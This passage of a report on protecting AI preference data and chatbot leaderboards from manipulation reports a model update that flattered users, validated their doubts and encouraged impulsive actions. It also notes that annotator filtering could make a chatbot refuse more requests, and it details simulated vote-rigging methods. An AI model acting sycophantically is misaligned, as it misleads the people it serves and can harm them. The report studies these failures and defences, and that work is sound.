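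Better models will also weaken the method by lowering honest people's scores. Suppose a future chatbot predicts people's choices so well that when it prefers A, two honest people both choose A on 92% of questions, both choose B on 2%, and differ on 6%. Their score is then 0.94 − 0.905 = 0.035. Distinguishing that score from zero takes about 300 questions per person, compared with 20 for a score of 0.28 at the same reliability. An honest person who always agreed with the chatbot would score exactly zero. The method is therefore a poor choice for factual questions that good chatbots get right, but control items can cover many of those.

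If models become clearly better than people at a task, peer scoring could reward shared mistakes. Two annotators who both believe a confident but false answer earn credit because they agree with each other and disagree with the model.

Finally, the guarantee covers only people who, on each question, either give their own view or ignore it, not those who blend it with the model's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove this with an example in which both people form their own opinion, look at the model's, and choose one of the two answers only if their own opinion and the model's both point to it. In one version, this raises their score by about 14% over honest reporting.

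They regard such strategies as complicated and unrealistic, since a cheat who has already done the work gains little by also consulting a model. That is true of lazy cheats, but an annotator who reads both answers, checks with a chatbot and then decides is also blending two opinions, and some developers ask annotators to work this way. Peer scoring can't show whether the chatbot helped the annotator notice a mistake or led them to abandon what they really preferred.

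## Protecting open votes and user ratings from organised manipulation

Peer scoring works only if several people answer the same questions. On a public voting site, visitors write their own prompts, so usually nobody else judges the same pair of answers. The operator can't easily mix in control items either. And anyone can vote, including people who want a particular chatbot to win.

The best-known site is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, the site picks two models, and their answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before then count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena also releases some of its votes to researchers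 and shares conversations with model developers, so a dishonest vote may also end up in someone's preference data.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking players by their match results. Reward models use the same formula, in which the gap between two scores sets the odds of winning, but they score single answers instead of whole chatbots.

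Suppose models A and B meet 100 times and A wins 60. The scores that make this result most probable differ by $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$. A is therefore about 70 points ahead on the chess-style scale that Arena displays, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

With more than two models, every score depends on the others. Suppose models A and B have each won 60 of 100 matches against C but have never been matched against each other. Both score 70 points above C. If C then wins ten more matches against B, B's lead over C shrinks to 32 points. This puts A nearly 40 points ahead of B without any new votes on A.

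This lets an operator rank hundreds of models without waiting for votes on every pair. But it also means the operator can't protect a model's rank by checking only the votes on that model.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated manipulation on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Many of the models could rise two or three places with about 2,000 dishonest votes, under 2% of the total. With up to 10,000, models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 could rise by more than ten.

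Manipulators can also raise a model's rank without anyone misreporting a preference, by adding prompts from an area where the model is strong or by entering extra copies of other models. In the researchers' tests, each method raised models by up to 15 places. Together they moved one model 45 places, although only nine models rose by more than ten.

These results follow two studies from January 2025, both of which ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with Arena's developers, estimated how many dishonest votes various changes to the leaderboard would take.

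| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The numbers in the last column are so much larger because the site picks the pairs, and a given model appears in only one or two comparisons in a hundred. Models near the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes on comparisons without a model can also change its rank substantially. In an idealised test with 20,000 new votes, manipulating every comparison raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when manipulating only the comparisons that included it.

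All of these are simulations, and they mostly assume that the manipulator can tell which models wrote the answers. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change the live rankings. In early 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard, though a successful attempt might well go unnoticed.

Rankings with more votes are also harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000 dishonest votes. Its code and search rankings are much more exposed because they have only about as many votes as the set in the experiment.

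Careless votes can do some of the same damage as deliberate manipulation. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that rankings become unreliable when only 10% of votes are poor, whether cast by cheats or by visitors who don't care about the result.

### Making dishonest votes expensive

The study with Arena's developers includes a simple formula for what an attack costs. An attacker who needs $N$ actions, with at most $m$ per account, has to open $A = N/m$ accounts, rounded up. If each account costs $a$, each action costs $b$, and software that recognises the models costs $s$, the attacker pays

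$$aA + bN + s.$$ With no defences at all, the researchers put the total at about $440.

**Login and verification** raise the price of an account. Suppose an attacker needs 45,000 comparisons to move a model from second place to first, and the site allows 50 per account. The attacker then needs 900 accounts, which cost $900 at $1 each, or $9,000 if phone verification raises the price to $10. Most honest people already have an email address or phone number, so they pay nothing. But the researchers warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Some first-time visitors will presumably leave at the login page, and the ranking will then reflect the tastes of those who stay.

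One proposal is to limit each account's activity to a threshold based on the behaviour of honest users, such as the median. About half of honest users would normally exceed the median, so that limit would restrict the most enthusiastic voters while hardly affecting newcomers.

The site can also make each action more expensive for an attacker. Requiring a CAPTCHA with every vote would add a small fee for the attacker, though it would also inconvenience honest voters. Rejecting previously used prompts could cost the attacker about $2.20 per action, or $99,000 for 45,000 comparisons. That figure assumes that the attacker has to build new recognition software for every prompt. Min and colleagues found that their software also worked on prompts it had never seen, so the real cost is probably much lower. The rule would also reject honest people who ask a common question.

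Fleisig and colleagues suggest stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. In the table above, the attacker votes on only 1.5% of the comparisons viewed, which is very unusual on a voting site. Honest visitors who can't decide would have to vote too, but the tie button mostly solves that problem.

None of these defences stops a rich attacker. The researchers who worked with Arena admit that somebody could hire many real people to vote. Even $99,000 is not much for a company that expects a higher rank to bring in customers or investors.

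### Discarding votes that contradict the win rates

Min and colleagues tested a filter that compares each vote with the models' existing scores. If model A has more than a 70% chance of beating model B based on those scores, the filter discards any vote for B. The two most effective kinds of manipulation still raised a model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest version of the filter.

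This benefit is too small to justify the harm to honest voters. Like a filter based on a reward model, a filter based on past win rates removes sincere disagreement, so if 75% of people prefer A, the record will show A winning every time. A new model that had bad luck in its first few matches would have trouble recovering, because the filter would throw out many of the votes that could correct its score. Old win rates may also go out of date if voters' standards rise, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues they do.

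The filter is especially unfair to people with unusual needs. Fleisig and colleagues found that adding votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model, Reka Core, from 33rd place to 18th, apparently because it was quite good at Hungarian. A Hungarian speaker who honestly prefers it to a higher-ranked model would repeatedly contradict the overall win rates, and the filter can't distinguish this person from one of Reka's supporters.

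### Looking for accounts that vote strangely

A gentler approach is to judge the account's whole record. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, and *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers about scientific literature, has adopted it. For each vote, the software calculates $p$, roughly the share of earlier votes on that pair that favoured the first model at least as strongly. It then combines the evidence from $j$ votes:

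$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i.$$

The software checks this total at five random points in the user's history and flags the user if the total at any of those points exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with $2j$ degrees of freedom.

Suppose a voter prefers the first model in 20 comparisons, and in each one only one in five earlier voters did. Each vote adds 3.22 to the voter's score, for a total of 64.4. This exceeds the threshold of 60.4 at the stricter of the two settings in the Chatbot Arena paper, so the software flags the voter. The voter may be trying to promote a model, or may just prefer short answers when most other voters prefer long ones.

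The researchers tried the test on 25 abnormal users, whom they had picked by hand for behaviour such as typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one of the normal ones. The paper calls this a true positive rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flags that were right (13 of 14). The sensitivity was only 52%. If 1% of 10,000 accounts were abnormal, a test with these rates would flag 52 of them along with about 400 honest people. (The false-positive rate of 4% rests on a single person, so it could easily be half or double that.)

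All the normal users had cast at least 50 votes, so the experiment doesn't show how the test treats newcomers. The test probably doesn't flag most of them, since a few votes contain little evidence either way. An attacker with many accounts that each vote a few times would probably avoid detection for the same reason.

People who type "hi" 100 times are also making little effort to avoid detection. Min and colleagues used a similar test on simulated attackers and at first caught several kinds. When one kind disguised its voting, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

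One response is to add a little noise to the published scores. An attacker who copies the public ranking to look normal would then copy its errors too, and the operator, who knows the real scores, could detect this. In the simulations with Arena's developers, adding more noise helped detect more attackers but also put more models in the wrong order. This seems an odd way to protect a ranking, although a small amount of noise might be acceptable where the scores are already uncertain.

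Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model. An honest person's votes on other models should sometimes help that model and sometimes hurt it, so a long run of votes that all help it is suspicious. This seems fairer than counting unusual votes, because a person with minority tastes will usually like several models that share a style rather than just one. But the operator has to know which votes belong to the same person, which may require a login. Fleisig and colleagues concede that the check is less effective against a group that divides the votes among its members, or someone who votes dishonestly only part of the time.

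### Balancing prompts and discouraging copies

Checking voters' accounts doesn't help against a large number of Hungarian prompts, because every vote may be sincere. The remedy is to sort prompts into groups and give each group a fixed weight, so that extra Hungarian prompts can't increase Hungarian's influence on the overall ranking.

Weighting each language equally gives honest minorities more influence, but it also lets manipulators do more damage with fewer votes by targeting small languages. If a site has 99,000 votes on English prompts and 1,000 on Hungarian ones, each Hungarian vote will count 99 times as much as an English one, whether or not it is honest. The operator could give small groups less weight, or publish a separate ranking for each language and let readers choose.

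It is also hard to know which groups to balance. Fleisig and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts sorted by traits such as creativity and mathematics, and models still rose by up to 14 places. An operator who balanced only languages would miss these gains.

Manipulation through extra copies of models needs a different fix. Fleisig and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. Adding a rival that a candidate usually beats therefore earns that candidate points. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented this sort of manipulation there. Nauru gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on, and manipulation seems much less effective there.

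A version of Nauru's rule for chatbots cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, and gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models, which is a disadvantage for people choosing between small, cheap models. A simpler rule, also from Fleisig and colleagues, is to stop anyone from entering many similar models at once.

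### Reporting near-ties as ties

The top models in a ranking can be so close that a few votes can change which one is first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes could put a different model first. This could happen without any cheating, since the effect would be the same if a few people had simply not voted. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the winner in a set of 57,477 votes by reversing three of them.

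Both teams searched for the most influential votes, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Still, if three votes determine which model ranks first, the top two are nearly tied, and the site shouldn't present one of them as the winner. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that moving one model far enough above another that their margins of error didn't overlap took 13 times as many votes on average.

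This is the easiest of the available defences to recommend because it discards nobody's vote. The researchers also suggest delaying updates when a result depends on a few votes, and collecting more votes on the pairs that matter. The burden falls mainly on developers of new models, who wait longer for a clear rank. Manipulation becomes harder but remains possible, because even 13 times a handful of votes is not many.

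Expert voters also help. In the same study, changing the winner required reversing 1.37% of the votes in MT-Bench, a smaller comparison, but only 0.01% in the Arena set. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's robustness to its expert annotators and carefully written prompts. A developer who needs a reliable answer can pay for a few thousand expert judgements, but will learn less about what ordinary users want.

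### What Arena has changed

Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a test for malicious users when the 2025 studies appeared, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and reported that the rankings hardly moved. This is mildly reassuring about the bad votes that the filters catch, but it isn't evidence about those they miss.

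Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. Previously, other members of an online community could vote too, which would have made it easier for a group to coordinate its votes on one comparison. In May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into blind comparisons. These add to the honest votes that a manipulator has to outweigh, although Arena had to correct them for two new biases, including a preference for the answer on the left.

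In June, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that also uses what people do, such as whether they download the file an agent made. A dishonest user could also download the file, but would have to sit through the whole task first.

Arena has replied publicly to a separate critique of its private testing of unreleased models, but none of these changes addresses what Fleisig and colleagues found about prompts and copies. In its FAQ, Arena still invites people to submit as many votes as they like. It also says there that it earns money by selling evaluations to customers including model developers, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers.

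### Sincere ratings that misled OpenAI

All these defences are meant to ensure that votes are genuine, but genuine ratings can still steer a model badly, as happened at OpenAI in spring 2025.

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began to restore the old version the next day.

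OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Even sincere ratings can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the user ratings have a weight of $w$, the totals are $0.8 + 0.5w$ and $0.6 + 0.9w$, so the flattering answer scores higher when $w$ exceeds 0.5.

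OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations, which sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI also says that ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

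Authenticity checks, such as a login or a test for odd voting, would not have caught the problem, because the people were real and their ratings presumably reflected what they thought. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI had good evidence about what users liked at the moment they clicked, and treated it as evidence about which answers were good for them. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

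The last promise is probably the most useful. eBird's reviewers can reject a record of a rare bird even if it is popular. The expert testers at OpenAI noticed something the ratings didn't show, but they had no comparable power to stop the release.

### Why a false vote can pay better than a false bird

A birder who invents a sighting gains a place in eBird's rankings, some admiration, or at most a slightly better job application, whereas a chatbot's rank affects publicity, funding and revenue, as Fleisig and colleagues point out. The birder also risks more, because a false record stays attached to their name, with a date and place, and another birder may question it years later. A voter on Arena has no public record to lose, and nobody can return to the vote and show that it was wrong.

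A false vote between two chatbots also has wider effects than a false robin sighting, which changes the map of one county. The vote slightly shifts the scores of all the other chatbots.

A single false vote has little effect on a chatbot's ranking, whereas one false eBird report of a blackbird can suggest that the species has reached Brazil. Changing a chatbot's ranking usually takes hundreds or thousands of votes, which can leave patterns in timing, accounts and internet addresses. An operator who keeps those details has a much better chance of noticing an organised campaign than eBird has of noticing one carefully falsified sighting.

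A voting site could also let people build a reputation, as citizen science projects do. Occasional control items, such as a false medicine dose, would be a better basis for reputation than agreement with other voters, which would exclude people with minority tastes. The site could count newcomers' votes provisionally until they had passed a few control items, and then count all their votes in full, including the early ones. Honest newcomers would lose only some time, while an attacker with 900 accounts would have to do the same work 900 times or pay a chatbot to do it.

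## Auditing accepted data and dealing with what is found

Every check misses some contamination, so a project needs to know how much remains in its accepted data. It can estimate this by examining a random sample far more carefully than it could examine the whole collection. iNaturalist has done this several times to check species names.

### iNaturalist's accuracy experiments

iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* describes the first experiment, which began in January 2024 with 1,000 randomly chosen observations. To judge an observation, a person had to have made at least three "improving" identifications of the species or group in question, meaning that they were the first to suggest a name that others later supported. iNaturalist invited 1,232 people and 887 took part. They covered 96% of the sample, with an average of four people per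 observation.

iNaturalist compared their identifications with the name each observation had when the sample was drawn, assuming that the validators were right.

| Observations | Correct | Uncertain | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Grade | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Research Grade and "Needs ID" | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| All, including casual records | 87% | 8% | 5% |

Thirteen of the 534 Research Grade records were wrong. In eight, validators chose a different species or group, and in three they thought the name was more precise than the photograph justified. The other two combined photographs of different organisms in one record. iNaturalist estimated from those two cases that about 350,000 of its observations had the same fault, and it added a new vote to deal with them. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three because it is based on only two cases, but even a rough figure required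 a random sample.

Later experiments matched validators to regions they knew, and the third and fourth used 10,000 observations each. The accuracy estimates for Research Grade records hardly changed, at 97%, 95% and 95%. In the more recent test that Callaghan and colleagues cite, 8% of records were uncertain, so the true accuracy is between 91% and 99%, depending on how many of those were right.

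A sample of this size can give a good estimate of average accuracy, but not of accuracy in rare categories. After two experiments, iNaturalist had only five Research Grade records of rare African insects. Three were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 15% to 95%. The third experiment did show that records of common European fungi were less reliable than those of most groups, with an estimated accuracy of 81% and a range of 68% to 91%. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports that the samples of rare species were still too small after four experiments and 12,464 Research Grade records. The average mostly reflects easily identified species such as mallards and monarch butterflies. Similarly, a developer who audits a random sample of votes will learn a lot about everyday questions but almost nothing about medical questions in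 Hungarian, unless they deliberately sample more of those.

The validators could also see the earlier identifications and each other's. This seems likely to have pushed the estimate up, though iNaturalist sees no reason why validators' mistakes should raise it rather than lower it. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, showing annotators a suggested label roughly doubled the share of suggestions they accepted. The effect is probably much smaller for iNaturalist's validators, who know far more about their subject than those annotators did and could give a broader name when unsure. It could be measured directly by giving the same difficult records to two groups and hiding the earlier names from one, as one user suggested.

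Some users also distrust validators whom iNaturalist chose by their record on the site. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports a separate, reassuring check, in which fifty experts reviewed plant records from three national parks in Western Australia and found that 97% of the Research Grade ones were accurate.

None of these experiments measures how many photographs are fake, because validators judged only whether the name fitted the picture. The results can't be used to detect a rise in AI images indirectly either. Members of the iNaturalist forum noticed in *Accuracy Experiment* that newer observations have more incorrect and uncertain names, but this is most likely because people have had less time to correct them.

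### What 1,400 flags can tell us

The only figure for AI images on iNaturalist is the number of flags. The Irish Examiner reported 1,400 flags and 610 million images, or about 2.3 flags per million images. The true number of AI images is almost certainly higher, because an image is counted only if somebody recognises it as AI-generated, knows about the flag and uses it.

The count also leaves out most edited photographs, because users are supposed to vote on those instead of flagging them. If Lees is right that edits are much more common than invented animals, the count misses most of the problem.

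A rising count would also be hard to interpret. If flags doubled next year, there might be twice as many fakes, or people might have learned how to spot them from a popular forum thread.

A random sample avoids this dependence on who happens to look, but it would have to be very large. Suppose specialists checked 12,464 images, the number of Research Grade records in the first four experiments, and found no fakes. If a sample of $n$ items contains no fakes, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. In this case the limit is 0.024%, which would still allow for almost 147,000 fakes among 610 million images. An audit of this size could rule out widespread fakery, but it couldn't distinguish 1,400 fakes from 100,000.

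A forum member proposed planting AI pictures through test accounts, which would be more informative. If users flagged 20 of 200 planted pictures, they would be catching about one fake in ten, so 1,400 flags would suggest roughly 14,000 fakes. The planted pictures would have to resemble the AI pictures people really upload and stay up long enough for users to find them.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

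AI text is common enough in crowd work that a sample of ordinary size should contain some, but specialists can't reliably recognise it. A developer can use a detector instead, as long as they correct for its mistakes.

The detector flags a share $s$ of the synthetic items (its sensitivity) and a share $f$ of the genuine ones (its false-positive rate). If a share $p$ of all items is synthetic, the total share flagged is

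$$g = sp + f(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{g - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the detector flags 6% of a random sample, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The corrected estimate is then (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

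In a dataset of 10,000 items, this means about 513 are synthetic. The detector flags 410 of them along with 190 genuine items. If the developer deletes everything flagged, 103 of the remaining 9,400 items are synthetic, or about 1.1%.

The answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated share of synthetic items |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 5.1% |
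| 3% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 2.6% |
| 6% | 0% |

An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, while an error of ten points in the sensitivity moves it by less than one. If the false-positive rate is really 6%, every flag could be a mistake. The formula can produce an estimate below zero, which means that the assumed false-positive rate is too high or that the sample had unusually few flags by chance.

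A developer therefore needs to measure the false-positive rate carefully on similar data from before capable models existed, as Zhang, Katoh and Pei did with survey answers from 2021. Their best detector flagged 6% of those answers and 31% of the later ones. The correction puts the AI-written share of the later answers at 27% if the detector caught every AI-written answer, which is the lower bound, and at 46% if it caught only 60% of them. The lower bound drops to 20% with a false-positive rate of 14%, the highest in any of their surveys.

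The old sample has to be large as well. If a detector flags 10 of 500 old texts, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 3.6%. The estimate in the example above would then range from 3.1% to 6.3%. With 5,000 old texts at the same measured rate, the range would narrow to between 4.6% and 5.6%. It therefore makes sense to test about as many old items as new ones, rather than spend the whole budget on the new data.

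Old data can also differ from new data for innocent reasons. Photographs from 2019 mostly come from phones that did less automatic processing, so a detector might flag few of them but flag many genuine photographs from a new phone. The developer would then mistake the effects of the phone's software for contributors' use of AI. To check for this, the developer could run the detector on a few hundred recent photographs from trusted people who also supply the original camera files.

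The developer has to measure sensitivity on fakes it makes itself, for example by asking several current chatbots to do the task, sometimes with instructions to write briefly and a little clumsily. Contributors who try to avoid detection may make better fakes, so the true sensitivity may be lower. If it were 40%, the estimate in the example would be 10.5% instead of 5.1%.

### Estimating the share of copied votes

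The same formula can estimate how many votes came from a chatbot, even though no detector can determine whether a single vote did. The developer treats agreement with the chatbot as a very poor detector. It flags every vote copied from that chatbot, so its sensitivity is close to 100%, but it also flags every honest vote that happens to agree.

To measure this false-positive rate, the developer has some people judge the same pairs of answers under supervision, without access to AI. Suppose these supervised judges agree with the chatbot 60% of the time, while the online crowd agrees 68% of the time. The estimated share of copied votes is (0.68 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 20%. With 2,000 votes from each group, the range due to chance alone is about 13% to 27%. Even this imprecise estimate would be enough to warn a developer that close results might be wrong.

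The weak point is the assumption that the supervised group has the same tastes as the honest part of the crowd. If honest contributors like the chatbot's style more than the supervised group does, they could agree with it 68% of the time without anyone copying it. The developer should recruit both groups in the same way as far as possible, and repeat the comparison with several chatbots, because contributors may not have used the one the developer picked.

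### Labelling, hiding and deleting

When an audit or a complaint turns up suspect items, the wildlife platforms mostly avoid deleting them.

| Mark | What happens to the picture | Who applies it | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over-edited" (eBird and Macaulay Library) | Stays public and searchable, with the tag | Curators and reviewers | A form requesting re-evaluation |
| "Artificial" (eBird and Macaulay Library) | Only the contributor and Cornell staff can see it | Curators and reviewers | The same form |
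| "Artificially Generated Content" (iNaturalist) | A notice replaces it, and the record drops to casual grade | Users | A comment on the flag, or a message to staff |

eBird's two tags reflect how much of the evidence survives. The upscaled finch gets the milder tag, because the picture is a poor version of a real photograph and the contributor can replace it with the original. The sparrow with the invented bill and throat stripe gets the stronger one, although the bird was real and correctly named. The tag applies to the picture, so the sighting can presumably stand without it, but eBird treats a rare record supported by a convincing AI image as falsified.

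iNaturalist's flag works faster because users don't have to wait for a curator, and eBird has not yet built a way for users to flag media on the page (they can report it through a form). But a mistaken or spiteful flag also takes effect immediately. Casual records don't go to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), so one wrong flag can remove a good record from the data that most scientists use until somebody reverses it.

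In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues of researchers who collect text from crowds, about twice as many excluded suspect answers (56.8%) as kept them with a label (27.3%). Labelling is usually better because it lets later researchers decide whether to use the answers. A developer could add a column to the dataset that records why a vote is suspect, which check marked it and when. If the check later turns out to have a 10% false-positive rate, the developer can restore the votes it wrongly marked.

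People may ignore the column, particularly if they download a public dataset and train on all of it. A developer who publishes data can reduce this risk by moving suspect rows from the main file to a separate one.

### People who are wrongly accused

In the example with 10,000 items, 190 of the 600 flagged items were genuine. If each genuine item came from a different worker and the developer refused to pay for flagged work, 190 people would not be paid for work they had done honestly.

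The risk of wrongly flagging an honest worker grows with the number of texts they submit. If a detector has a 2% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, an honest worker who submits 50 texts has a 64% chance of at least one flag. A developer who banned people after a single flag would lose nearly two thirds of the honest workers who submit that many. Somebody who used a chatbot for all 50 would get about 40 flags, so a threshold of ten would separate the two groups almost perfectly. But a detector's errors are often not independent. It may repeatedly flag the same honest person because of how they write, perhaps because they are writing in a second language.

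The wildlife platforms generally talk to contributors before penalizing them. iNaturalist asks users to assume that others mean well and to leave a civil comment explaining the rule. It usually suspends only users who continue after a warning, though malicious or large-scale uploading can lead to immediate suspension. eBird takes no further action over a single bad picture if the contributor corrects it. Researchers who hire crowd workers are less lenient. Many of those whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed blocked workers they suspected, and seven withheld payment.

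An appeal is useful only if the accused person has evidence. A photographer can often produce the original camera file, and a writer may have earlier drafts. An annotator who clicked on answer A has no such record, so they can't prove their innocence.

The developer should therefore decide separately what to do with the data and what to do about the annotator. Weak evidence is enough to leave a vote out of a training run, since the annotator loses nothing if they are still paid. Refusing payment or closing an account requires much stronger evidence, such as repeated failures on several unrelated checks, and a person should review the case first. This policy means paying for some copied votes, but that usually costs little compared with training a model on the data. The policy also gives honest annotators less reason to leave.

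### Copies in other databases and models

A correction on the original platform doesn't reach every copy of the data. Callaghan and colleagues explain that each week iNaturalist exports its eligible Research Grade records to GBIF and updates earlier ones. A flagged record should therefore disappear from GBIF fairly soon. But an ecologist who downloaded the data a month earlier still has the record and may not hear about the flag.

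Callaghan and colleagues recommend that researchers record the download date, the filters they used and the identifier of each observation. An ecologist can later use the identifiers to check whether any records behind a surprising result, such as the supposed blackbird in Brazil, have lost their grade.

Preference data need the same identifiers so that a developer can remove an account's copied votes from the main database. But those votes may already be in a public release, a filtered subset and another company's training mix. Version numbers and a public list of withdrawn rows give other users a chance to update their copies.

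A trained model is harder to correct. Nobody can simply delete a bad photograph from Merlin or a bad vote from a reward model, because neither model stores its training data as separate items. The reliable remedy is to retrain without the suspect items, which is practical for a small reward model but very expensive for a large chatbot. Developers should at least keep a list of the items used in each training run, so that when they find a bad item they know which models were trained on it.

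### When a filter changes the answer

Removing suspect data can distort a dataset as much as leaving it in. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate this in their study of annotators who contradict themselves. Some of their evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request.

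The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore raised the average rating and flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests, although nobody had decided that it should.

Ghafouri and colleagues see the link between inconsistency and leniency as a sign that unstable answers distort the data, and they may be right. An annotator who can't decide whether sabotaging a reactor is harmful provides little information. But the link might partly come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whether or not they have thought about their ratings. A filter for inconsistency would keep that person and might remove someone trying to make finer distinctions.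 The researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

They also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, and that it persisted among people who passed attention checks. So a developer can't avoid the problem by selecting annotators for these traits or adding attention checks.

Using a consistency filter to catch copied answers could do more harm than good. A chatbot will often give similar ratings to two versions of the same prompt, so an annotator who copies it will look consistent. The filter would then keep that annotator and remove people whose own judgments vary.

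### An audit plan for a preference dataset

A developer with, say, 100,000 votes could carry out an audit in five steps.

1. **Sample.** Draw 2,000 votes at random for the overall estimate. Then draw a few hundred extra votes from each type of question where copying seems likely or a mistake would be serious, such as long technical answers. Report these groups separately, or weight them by their real share of the dataset.

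2. **Check.** Ask supervised people to judge the same pairs without AI and, unlike iNaturalist's validators, without seeing the recorded votes. Show each of them some pairs twice, a few days apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest small sets of repeated items for this purpose, and they show how much honest people disagree with themselves. Put the pairs to several popular chatbots as well.

3. **Estimate.** Use the correction to work out what share of votes people copied, and give a range that allows for chance and for different assumptions about the supervised group. For questions with a checkable answer, such as a medicine dose, also count how many recorded votes were wrong.

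4. **Retrain.** Train one reward model on all the votes, a second without the votes from suspect accounts, and a third without an equal number of votes picked at random. The third model is needed because any model may change a little when it has less data. Repeat each training run a few times, since results also vary by chance.

5. **Compare.** Test the models on new pairs that supervised people have judged, and look closely at the pairs on which the models disagree. Wu's experiments suggest that the standard accuracy score alone could miss serious damage, so also compare how a chatbot behaves after training with each reward model.

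If removing the suspect votes makes no more difference than removing random ones, the developer can keep them with a label. Undetected copies probably do little harm either, as long as they resemble the detected ones, but a deliberate attacker would try to make them different. If removal brings the model closer to the supervised judgements, the developer should leave the suspect votes out. If it moves the model further away, the filter has probably removed votes from people with unusual but genuine preferences, and the developer should restore them.
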